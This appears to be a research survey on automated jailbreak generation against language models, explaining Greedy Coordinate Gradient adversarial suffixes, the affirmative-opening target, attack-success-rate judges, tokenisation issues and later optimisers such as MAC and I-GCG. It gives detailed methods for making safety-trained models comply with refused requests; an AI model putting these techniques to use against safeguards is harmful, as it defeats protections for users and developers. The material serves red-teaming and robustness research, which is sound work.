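# Automated generation of jailbreak prompts for language models, and how realistic the prompts are

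## Jailbreaks, refusals and how an attack is scored

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. Since 2023 researchers have also used algorithms to find them, and the resulting prompts range from fluent persuasion to strings of word fragments and punctuation that nobody would type. Researchers use these prompts to find weaknesses in models and to compare defences, but they disagree about how much they can learn from the results about ordinary use.

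### How a chat model answers or refuses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) write this as p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it. For example, the next token after "Barack" is almost always "Obama", though an unusual context can make a closing bracket more likely (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). To produce a reply, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding), or it can sample,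 so the same prompt may get different replies. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens.

A chat product wraps the user's message in a longer text. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, usually comes first, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn comes last. The user controls only the part in between. Carlini and colleagues point out that this makes an attack harder, because the attacker cannot choose the tokens directly before the reply.

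A model trained only to continue internet text follows instructions poorly and has no particular tendency to refuse them, so developers train it further. Instruction tuning uses examples of tasks described as instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then pushes the model towards replies that human annotators prefer. Where annotators prefer a polite refusal to a harmful answer, the opening words of a refusal become very probable after a harmful request, and the opening words of a compliant answer become improbable but not impossible. Carlini and colleagues found that a model which begins its reply with harmful text goes on producing it without further pressure from the attacker, so an attack can concentrate on the first few tokens of the reply.

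Hand-written jailbreaks usually use a story to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. An early one told ChatGPT that the user was a researcher who needed test cases of what a model should not say. Automated methods try many candidate prompts and keep those that improve a numerical score, so the result may be unreadable unless the score includes readability. The best-known method leaves the request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens chosen to make the model comply instead of refusing.

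Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send text and read replies. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, note that someone who holds the weights of an open model hardly needs a jailbreak, since a little further training can remove the refusals completely. White-box search is still useful because a prompt found on an open model may also work on a closed one, and because the search gives researchers an idea of a model's worst-case behaviour, whether or not a real attacker would run it.

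### Why text is hard to search

Researchers had been using gradients to fool image classifiers for about a decade before they could do the same to chat models. A pixel's brightness is nearly continuous, so an attacker can compute the gradient, adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeat. When Carlini and colleagues did this to open models that accept both images and text, the attack produced the toxic output they wanted in 100% of cases.

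Text can't be changed in such small steps, because there is no token a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". The gradient may point towards a better position in the model's internal space, but usually no token has that position. Trying every suffix is also infeasible, since a suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about 10⁹⁰ forms.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a useful compromise, which was to let the gradient suggest swaps. They represented each character as a row of zeros with a single one marking which character it is. The gradient of the classifier's loss J with respect to that row gives an estimate of what would happen if character a became character b:

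estimated change in loss = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible swap at every position, whereas testing the swaps exactly would take a separate run for each. In one example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, changing one letter of "mood" in a news story about Soweto changed the classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). An attacker allowed to change up to a tenth of the characters fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when the wrong answer had to reach 90% confidence. The tension between making an attack work and making it read naturally predates chat models. When Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped whole words and required each swap to preserve the meaning and grammar, they could build only 41 adversarial sentences, 2% of the sentences the classifier had labelled correctly.

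*AutoPrompt* (2020) applied the idea to prompts, to draw knowledge out of a model rather than attack it. The method adds the same few "trigger" tokens to every input and improves them step by step. At each step, it uses the gradient to shortlist the k most promising replacements for one trigger token, then tests them by running the model with each one.

By mid-2023, researchers had tried such methods on safety-trained chat models, mostly without success. Carlini and colleagues tested two of the strongest: ARCA, which generalises HotFlip, and GBDA, which turns the choice of tokens into a continuous optimisation problem. The attacker could alter 30 tokens and had to make the model emit a short toxic phrase. Against Vicuna, an open model trained to avoid such output, ARCA succeeded 6% or 8% of the time, depending on where the altered tokens were placed, while GBDA succeeded at most 1% of the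 time.

Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak. One result already pointed to weak attacks: in one of the two positions, ARCA did no better against LLaMA (2%), which had no safety training. To test the attacks directly, Carlini and colleagues built puzzles with known solutions. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, a small model, emit a very unlikely token, then tested whether each attack could find any input with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The failure of these attacks was therefore not evidence that a model was safe, and the team conjectured that a better optimiser would break aligned models through text alone. A month later, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that confirmed the conjecture.

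### What counts as a success

Nearly all results in this field come as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the attack obtains a response judged compliant. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for one harmful behaviour y as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the attack prompts, f(xᵢ) is the target model's reply, and c is a judge that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Three things can move this number without any change in the model: the requests, the judge and the number of tries.

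The requests often come from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG. It contains 500 harmful strings, 16 tokens long on average, and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. The attack must make the model output a string exactly, but any reasonable attempt to comply with an instruction counts as success. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the AutoPrompt optimiser scored much higher on behaviours than on strings, with 95% against 25% on Vicuna-7B and 45% against 3% on Llama 2 7B.

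AdvBench has known flaws. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of AdvBench's 520 behaviour prompts ask for essentially the same instructions. Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts in six categories. They chose prompts that leading models refuse and whose answers a person can check. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, is broader, with 510 behaviours, 400 of them text only. They removed requests that many people would make for innocent reasons.

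The simplest judge checks the reply against a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if none appear. This takes little compute and is reproducible, but a reply can avoid every phrase on the list and still be a joke, a digression or nonsense. The result also depends on how many tokens the model may generate, which Mazeika and colleagues found can shift an attack success rate scored this way by up to 30%.

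Human judgment is the usual reference, but it is slow and expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 to have five people rate 1,361 replies, then compared automated judges with the median human score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Average bias | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness prompt | +0.208 | 0.262 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 |
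| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 |

The last two are model graders, and they rest on different ideas of success. The HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, asks whether the target model tried. Code that does not run still counts, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's safety from its competence. The StrongREJECT grader also asks whether the answer would be of use:

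score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and specificity and convincingness are rated from 1 to 5, then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply that does not refuse and gets 3 out of 5 for specificity and 5 out of 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. Scoring the quality of answers as well as refusal matters because Souly and colleagues also found that the jailbreaks that best overcome refusal tend to make a model's answers worse.

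A judge's mistakes feed straight into the result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation for a single reply per request. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures it wrongly passes, then

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares several judges with three expert annotators and reports a 23% false-positive rate for the phrase list from the GCG work. If the list also caught 90% of real successes, an attack that actually works on 10% of requests would appear to work on about 30%.

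The accuracy of model graders is less settled than the table suggests. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on 400 human-labelled replies and found 89.5% agreement for StrongREJECT, 88.3% for HarmBench and 92.3% for the best, JADES, which breaks each request into sub-questions. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four automated judges, including the HarmBench classifier, performed close to chance on replies from four open models under attack. Part of the gap comes from the choice of replies, because the labellers saw only those that a StrongREJECT grader had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals. However, an ASR counts flagged replies, and the labellers rated 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged replies as harmless. Missing refusals also can't explain the whole gap, because Mu still found 93% agreement for StrongREJECT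 on a second dataset, all from GPT-4o mini, that contained no refusals. A grader's accuracy on one set of models and attacks seems to be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

The number of tries is the easiest factor to overlook. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which a rival method scored 89% and GCG 31%. The rival succeeded on a request if any of 392 replies did, while GCG had only one reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. They also sent requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature, and got an ASR of 83%. Many of those requests were barely harmful, so the figure overstates the danger, but it shows how much repetition alone can raise an ASR. More tries also give a lenient judge more chances to wrongly count a reply as a success. In one comparison in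 *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples very many replies had the highest ASR before correction for judge error and the lowest after it.

### Perplexity, and two questions to keep apart

An ASR leaves open whether a prompt resembles anything a person would write. The usual measure of that is perplexity, which records how improbable a text is under a language model. For a text of n tokens,

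perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If a model gives four tokens of ordinary prose probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Four unrelated tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.0001 have a perplexity of about 3,160. Attack strings from unconstrained optimisation also tend to have high perplexity, as Jain and colleagues observe, which is why some defences filter on it. However, low perplexity only means that the text is predictable to a model, and a fluent prompt can still be one that no user would send.

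Research on generated jailbreaks needs to establish both whether an attacker can find some input that breaks the model and how often the inputs people really send will break it. One working prompt, however odd it looks, is enough to show that an attacker can succeed. How often real inputs break the model depends on how common each kind of input is, which an attack success rate (ASR) over a few hundred requests picked by researchers doesn't measure.

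## Greedy Coordinate Gradient: building a suffix from a model's gradients

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) improves an adversarial suffix one token at a time. It needs white-box access because every step uses the model's gradients. Zou and colleagues built it almost entirely from existing parts, including HotFlip's gradient estimate and AutoPrompt's shortlist. They attribute its success to how they combined these parts.

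### The objective: an affirmative opening

An optimiser needs a number to reduce. Ideally that number would measure how likely the model is to comply in any way at all. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write it as

ideal loss = −log Σ p(y | x)

where x is the input and the sum runs over every reply y that would count as a success. Nobody can compute this sum in practice, because a request has far too many possible compliant replies.

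GCG searches for any suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a compliant opening, such as "Sure", and leaves the rest of the reply open. Zou and colleagues expected that a model that had begun to comply would continue. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already tried telling models to start with "Sure", with limited success. Zou and colleagues also considered targeting one complete reply, but rejected this because other compliant replies may be more probable and because a suffix fitted to one reply would be of little use with another request.

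The target opening also repeats the request. If the request were "Write a poem about autumn", the target would be "Sure, here is a poem about autumn". In earlier attacks on models that accept images, "Sure" alone had often been enough as a target. In text, however, a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke could also make it begin with "Sure", which would give a low loss without producing the poem. Such a suffix is much less likely to give a low loss when the target also mentions the poem.

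The loss that GCG reduces is the token-forcing loss, the negative log probability of the target opening:

L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the target, and x is everything before the reply: the system prompt, the request, the suffix and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The algorithm may change only the suffix. If a three-token target has probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. A loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to begin its reply with the target. Some papers, such as *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024), divide the sum by the number of target tokens so that losses can be compared across targets of different lengths. To compute the loss, the software places the target after the prompt and reads all the probabilities from one forward pass, so the model doesn't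 have to write a reply.

### One step of the search

The search usually starts from a row of exclamation marks, which has little effect on the reply. The simplest way to improve it would be to test every possible single-token swap and keep the one with the lowest loss. This procedure is greedy coordinate descent: "greedy" because each step takes the best immediate improvement, and "coordinate" because each step changes one position. Testing every swap would take too long, so GCG first makes a shortlist from the gradient, as AutoPrompt does. One step goes as follows:

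1. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each suffix token's one-hot indicator, the row of zeros with a single one that HotFlip also uses.
2. At each position, rank the vocabulary by this gradient and shortlist the k tokens with the largest predicted fall in loss.
3. Draw a random batch of B swaps, each made by picking a position at random and then a random token from that position's shortlist.
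4. Run the model on each of the B changed suffixes and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the changed suffix with the lowest loss, and start again from there.

It may seem odd to take a gradient with respect to a token, which is only an entry in a list. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain why it is possible. A model normally turns a token into a vector by looking up a row in a table called the embedding matrix. Multiplying the one-hot row by that matrix gives the same vector, and multiplication has a derivative, whereas a lookup does not. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, write the resulting gradient for token i at position t as

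Gₜ,ᵢ = gₜ · Wᵢ

where gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at position t, and Wᵢ is token i's row in the embedding matrix. One backward pass gives gₜ for every position, and scoring a token then takes only a dot product. The predicted change from replacing the current token c with token i is Gₜ,ᵢ − Gₜ,c, the same difference that HotFlip uses. Because Gₜ,c is the same for every candidate at a given position, it has no effect on the ranking there. It does vary between positions, so GCG makes a separate shortlist for each.

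An invented example shows why the exact test matters. Suppose the request is "What colour should I paint my door?" and the target opening is the single token "Purple". With the current suffix, "Purple" has a probability of about 13.5%, which is a loss of 2.0. The batch contains three swaps:

| Swap | Predicted change | Predicted loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| B | −0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
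| C | −0.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

A method that relied only on the gradient would choose A and make the suffix slightly worse. GCG keeps B, which raises the probability of "Purple" to about 25%, and then recomputes the gradient for the new suffix. If all three exact losses had been above 2.0, the published algorithm would still have kept the lowest, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

The gradient usually predicts the effect of a token swap poorly. It describes how the loss would change after a very small movement from the current token's vector, but a swap jumps all the way to another token's vector, and the error tends to grow with the length of the jump. Li and colleagues compared the predicted and true rankings of shortlisted tokens in 640 samples and found an agreement of 0.044, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

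Li and colleagues looked only at tokens already on the shortlist, so their result doesn't mean the gradient is useless. Cardoso and colleagues also drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary. Their task was a harmless one, finding text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Helpful swaps were more common among the tokens the gradient ranked highly. Within the shortlist, they were spread almost evenly across the ranks, though the top ranks contributed more than their share of the largest improvements. The gradient also consistently undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. It is therefore good enough to discard most of the vocabulary but a poor guide to which shortlisted token is best.

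GCG compensates for inaccurate gradient predictions by testing many candidate swaps per step, whereas HotFlip tested one. *GlitchMiner* (2024) gives this reason for the large batches in both AutoPrompt and GCG. Since GCG chooses among the candidates by their exact loss, an attacker can do without the exact gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces it with an approximation from a small linear model and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged.

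### The cost of a run

Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, a shortlist of k = 256 tokens per position, a batch of B = 512 swaps and 500 steps. Llama 2 and Vicuna have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which gives the following counts:

| Quantity | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible swaps per step | 20 × 32,000 | 640,000 |
| Shortlisted swaps per step | 20 × 256 | 5,120 |
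| Swaps tested per step | batch size | 512 |
| Loss evaluations per run | 512 × 500 | 256,000 |

GCG thus tests fewer than one in a thousand of the possible swaps at each step. Testing them all for 500 steps would take 320 million evaluations. In practice there are a little fewer possible swaps, because GCG considers only tokens made of ASCII characters (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025, *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*). The reported batch size also varies. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later summary for general readers by Zou, Wang and colleagues, gives about 200 candidates per update.

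Nearly all the computation goes into testing candidates, not into the 500 backward passes. On Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues needed 49 minutes per run with a batch of 512. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, used half that batch size and twice as many steps, again for a total of 256,000 evaluations, and spent 122 hours on 100 requests, or about 73 minutes each. This is feasible for a researcher with a good graphics processor, but it is a lot of computation for a suffix that may only work for one request.

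### One suffix for many requests

The universal version of GCG looks for a single suffix that works with many requests. Each training request has its own target opening and loss, and the algorithm tries to reduce the sum of these losses. To make the shortlists, it clips each request's gradient to unit length, which limits how far any one request can dominate, and then adds the gradients together. It tests each candidate suffix on the current training requests and keeps the one with the lowest total loss.

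The search starts with a single request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the requests so far, up to 25 in Zou and colleagues' experiments. They found that this gave better results than starting with all the requests at once. With all 25 in use, a batch of 512 candidates requires 12,800 loss evaluations per step, but the finished suffix can be appended to any new request without another search.

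The same sum can include losses from several models. If the models share a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, their gradients refer to the same vocabulary and the algorithm can add them directly. Zou and colleagues did this with two sizes of Vicuna, adding two Guanaco models in one run, and then tried the resulting suffixes on commercial chatbots.

A universal suffix can have a harmless target. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, trained three open models never to use the word "purple". The trained models avoided the word on all 285 test questions that invited it, such as what colour red and blue make. Kim and colleagues then used GCG on 10 training questions to find suffixes that made a reply begin with "Purple". With these suffixes, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. A lenient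 judge can't explain this result, because anyone can check whether a reply contains "purple".

### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three earlier optimisers on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B Chat. The optimised tokens made up the whole user message for AdvBench's exact strings and came after the instruction for its behaviours. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

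| Model | Method | Exact strings | Behaviours, one suffix each | Universal suffix, 25 training behaviours | Universal suffix, 100 held-out behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
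| | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

PEZ, like GBDA, searches in a continuous space. It adjusts vectors using gradients taken at nearby real tokens, then replaces the final vectors with real tokens. Zou and colleagues remark that attacking a model through unrestricted continuous vectors is fairly easy, but the resulting vectors usually match no tokens. GBDA and PEZ never produced an exact string, even with 16 random starts for each target.

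AutoPrompt comes closer to GCG's performance, and equals it on held-out behaviours on Vicuna-7B. GCG does better only on harder tests, where the model must output an exact string or has had stronger safety training. Both methods ran with the same suffix length, shortlist size, batch size and number of steps, so they used about the same amount of computation. AutoPrompt picks one position before each step and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads its batch over all 20 positions, testing about 26 replacements at each.

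Zou and colleagues call the effect of this change surprisingly large but don't analyse it in detail. A likely reason is that AutoPrompt mostly wastes a step when it picks a poor position. Suppose only 4 of the 20 positions currently have a shortlisted swap that would lower the loss. AutoPrompt would pick one of them in one step out of five on average, and its other steps would not lower the loss. GCG would test about 100 swaps at those four positions in every step. AutoPrompt also can't fill its batch of 512 under these settings, since a single position has only 256 shortlisted tokens.

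On Llama 2, one universal suffix succeeded on 88% of requests, while suffixes made for each request separately succeeded on 56%, even though each of those only had to work on one request. Training on many requests may rule out suffixes that lower the loss for a single request without producing an answer. The evidence that universal suffixes work better in general is mixed. Liao and Sun got 20% with separate suffixes and 23% with a universal one on 30 randomly chosen requests. On a different set of 100 requests, the rates were 1% and 39%, but they had picked 56 of those requests because separate searches had already failed on them.

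### Later measurements of the same attack

The 2023 figures describe old models, and later researchers have not always reproduced them. Liao and Sun counted a reply as harmful only if both a list of refusal phrases and a trained classifier did so. Zhu and colleagues labelled replies by hand and required a complete, realistic answer to one of 50 highly harmful requests. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, used GPT-4 as the judge. Li and colleagues averaged two graders' scores and took the best result from ten suffixes per request. On Llama 2, with a separate search for each request, ordinary GCG produced these results:

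| Measurement | Requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 100 | 56% |
| Liao and Sun | 30 | 20% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 50 | about 10% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 100 | 40% |
| Li and colleagues | 100 | 58% to 66%, depending on batch size |

The choice of judge probably accounts for much of this spread, though the requests and the number of tries also differ. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) confirms that GCG's measured success rate is much higher when responses are checked against a list of refusal phrases than when GPT-4o grades them. The phrase list was almost useless for the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, because the model's reasoning text rarely contained an explicit refusal phrase.

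GCG's success rate does not decline steadily on newer models. Eddoubi and colleagues report 94% for Mistral 7B, 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and 11% for DeepSeek 7B. With a batch of only 64, Li and colleagues measured 48% on Qwen3-4B, 65% on Llama 3.1 8B and 78% on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from February 2026. Zhu and colleagues, using a stricter standard, found only about 10% on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They also found that the rate on Gemma 2 could reach nearly 40% when scored by common automated judges, so some of the higher figures for recent models may depend heavily on the grader. All of these are small open models, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

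GCG can optimise tokens anywhere in the prompt, but their position also affects how often the attack succeeds. When Eddoubi and colleagues put the tokens before the request instead of after it, the success rate rose from 45% to 60% on Qwen2.5 and fell from 94% to 71% on Mistral.

### Why a low loss may not produce an answer

GCG can make the target opening very probable and still fail. The probability of an opening is the total probability of all replies that start with it, including jokes, digressions and refusals as well as compliant answers. Thompson and Sklar observed that Llama 2 and Phi-3, both strongly trained to refuse, often gave the target opening and then refused, so an attack could fail even with a loss near zero. In an example from Geisler and colleagues, a suffix gave the target opening a probability of more than 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model continued with a harmless reply.

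Thompson and Sklar traced some of these failures to suffixes the search found that contained part of the target opening and encouraged the model to repeat it. This shortcut lowers the loss quickly but does nothing about the rest of the reply. After such a prompt, Llama 2 was especially likely to give the opening and then refuse.

To see how common this was, Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 replies to GCG attacks on four models. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but they failed in different ways. Llama 2 mostly refused outright and gave an evasive or unrealistic answer 24% of the time. Gemma 2 rarely refused outright and nearly always gave an answer that was incomplete or didn't do what was asked, for example by treating the request as a joke. As the loss fell, outright refusals became rarer and these other failures more common, but the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

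Zhu and colleagues began each model's reply with the target opening, which has the same effect as a loss of zero, and let the model continue. Failure rates remained high, so a better optimiser would not have solved the problem. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained newer models to recover after this well-known opening.

Other objectives have loopholes too. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes an attack that made a list of common refusal phrases unlikely, instead of making an affirmative opening likely. The paper reports that Llama 2 tended toward Shakespearean English under this attack and still refused, but in words that were not on the list.

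The average loss can also be low when the model is unlikely to start its reply with the target's first token. Suppose a target has 20 tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 5% and each of the others 99%. The average loss per token is only about 0.16, but the model will usually begin with something other than "Sure". The high probabilities of the later tokens don't help, because they apply only if the reply has already begun with the target. Liao and Sun found this pattern in low-loss suffixes that failed on Llama 2. The loss on the first token was still high, so the model tended to open with a refusal and continue refusing.

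They also found that many of the suffixes GCG had discarded for their higher loss worked. When they tried every candidate from the search instead of only the one with the lowest loss, success on Llama 2 rose from 20% to 77%, with an average of more than 12,000 working suffixes per request. Some of this rise may come from judge errors, which add up over so many tries. But the loss was clearly a poor way to choose among finished suffixes.

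### Suffixes that cannot be typed

GCG works on tokens, but a user of a chat product can only send text. The attacker has to convert the finished suffix to text, which the product's tokenizer then splits into tokens again. The new tokens may differ from the ones GCG optimised. For example, if a suffix contains the token "pur" followed by "ple", the tokenizer may encode "purple" as one token. The model then receives an input whose loss GCG never measured, and the attack may stop working.

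The original GCG code handles this by converting each candidate suffix to text and back, and discarding those that change. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing attacks, points out that this check covers only the suffix. Tokens can also merge where the suffix meets the request before it or the text that the chat product adds after it. If a request ends in "sun" and the suffix begins with "flower", the two may merge into "sunflower" even though the suffix passes the check. The fix is to tokenise the entire conversation at once and check the result.

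Such merges are uncommon among candidates but affect most searches. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates, the fuller check found that another 2% of candidates were token sequences that no text could produce, and at least one appeared in 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check were unreachable. Correcting these and other tokenisation errors, such as misplaced spaces, raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, so an attack may look weak only because of a bug in its code.

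### When the loss stops falling

The loss usually falls fast at first and then levels off, as it did about halfway through the run when Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix against four models. More computation helps only a little. When Li and colleagues raised the batch from 64 to 512 on Llama 2, the run time rose from 7 minutes to 49, the final loss fell from 0.350 to 0.247, and the success rate rose from 58% to 66%.

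One cause is that GCG changes a single token at a time, so it can get stuck at a suffix where no single swap helps but two swaps together would. Where it gets stuck depends partly on chance, since the batches are random. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text in their harmless task, and the gap between the best and worst runs was typically a fifth of the strongest activation they had on record for the feature. Starting from fluent text instead of random tokens gave a better result in 62% of cases. GCG also doesn't record which suffixes it has tested, and Li and colleagues found that about 6% of its evaluations were repeats.

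The choice of target can make the search harder. For one harmful request, Thompson and Sklar found that Llama 3 8B gave "Here" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ as the first word of its reply, and "Sure" only 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. These probabilities correspond to first-token losses of about 12 and 32, so a search for a suffix that produces "Sure" starts much further from its goal. When Zhu and colleagues shortened "Sure, here" to "Here" in the targets for Llama 3, GCG consistently reached lower losses and succeeded more often.

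Safety training can also make the search harder without making the model safe. Kim and colleagues found that GCG needed 20 tokens and 100 steps to make an ordinary Llama model begin with "Purple", and at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps after the model was trained to avoid the word. They then trained the model on GCG suffixes as well, and it avoided the word every time they tested it with new suffixes built against the earlier version. A fresh search against the retrained model took 300 tokens and 2,300 steps, but the resulting suffix cut the avoidance rate to 8.7%. A test with the standard 20 tokens and 500 steps would have made the retrained model look much more robust than it was.

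## Stronger token optimisers, including those designed by AI agents

GCG's gradient is a poor predictor of a token swap's effect, and GCG changes only one token at a time and spends nearly all its computation testing candidates. Researchers have since worked on each of these weaknesses, mostly keeping GCG's aim of lowering the token-forcing loss and testing on Llama 2 7B. Other optimisers also try to produce fluent text.

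### Getting more out of the gradient

Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, rank replacement tokens by a running average of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. They call the method MAC. At each step, the average m becomes

m ← μ · m + (1 − μ) · g

where g is the new gradient and μ controls how slowly old gradients fade. With μ = 0.6, the newest gradient has 40% of the weight and the one before it 24%. Averaging should help most with a universal suffix, because MAC takes the training requests in turn and each may favour different tokens. In runs of only 20 steps on Vicuna-7B, it raised the average success rate of universal suffixes from 38.1% to 48.6%, but that of suffixes for single requests only from 75% to 76%. Even the larger gain is uncertain. Each average covers five runs, and the standard deviation between runs was about 9 points for GCG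 and 15 for MAC.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, changed the gradient itself. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds the result of its own calculation R to its input z:

zₘ₊₁ = zₘ + Rₘ(zₘ)

A changed token can therefore affect the reply directly, through the copy of z that each block passes on, or indirectly, through the calculations R. The gradient adds the contributions of these two routes, but on Llama 2 they pointed in opposite directions in most blocks. The team also replaced the activations on each route with those from a slightly altered prompt, and found that the direct route had a much larger effect on the loss. They therefore halved R's contribution to the gradient at every block, which raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 38% to 62%. Shrinking the direct route's contribution instead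 reduced the success rate to zero.

A second change replaces the gradient at one token position in a middle layer with the direction the search has already moved the activations there. With both changes, the success rate reached 68%. For universal suffixes, the average success rate over ten runs rose from 26.68% to 60.32%. Individual GCG runs ranged from 0.4% to 55.8%, so a comparison based on one universal suffix per method is unreliable.

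The 38% baseline comes from a lower-compute version of GCG that tests 20 candidates per step. With the usual 512, GCG reached 44%. The improved method still did much better, and took 3 minutes per suffix instead of 85.

TAO, a 2026 method among the 33 optimisers that *Claudini* (2026) compares, changes how the search uses the gradient to pick candidates. GCG's ranking mixes direction and distance, so a token can rank highly just because its vector is far from the current one, even though the gradient is least reliable for distant tokens. TAO first keeps the tokens that lie in the most promising direction, then favours those with a larger predicted fall in loss.

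### Several tokens at a time, and several searches

Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, combined three changes in a method called I-GCG. The first lets the search replace several tokens in one step. After testing single swaps as usual, I-GCG takes the best seven and merges them cumulatively: the best two together, then the best three, and so on. It keeps the merged suffix with the lowest loss. The second change starts the search from a suffix that already works for an easier request. The third adds a phrase to the target opening in which the model comments on its own answer. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, the results were:

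| Version | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG | 54% | 510 |
| Multi-token updates | 72% | 418 |
| Better starting suffix | 68% | 64 |
| Longer target | 82% | 955 |
| All three | 100% | 55 |

The longer target had the largest effect on success, but it makes the search harder. The step counts for the better start leave out the work of finding the first suffix. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) adds some of the missing combinations. Multi-token updates and a better start reached 98% without the longer target, but multi-token updates with the longer target reached only 62%, less than either change alone, so the gains don't simply add up.

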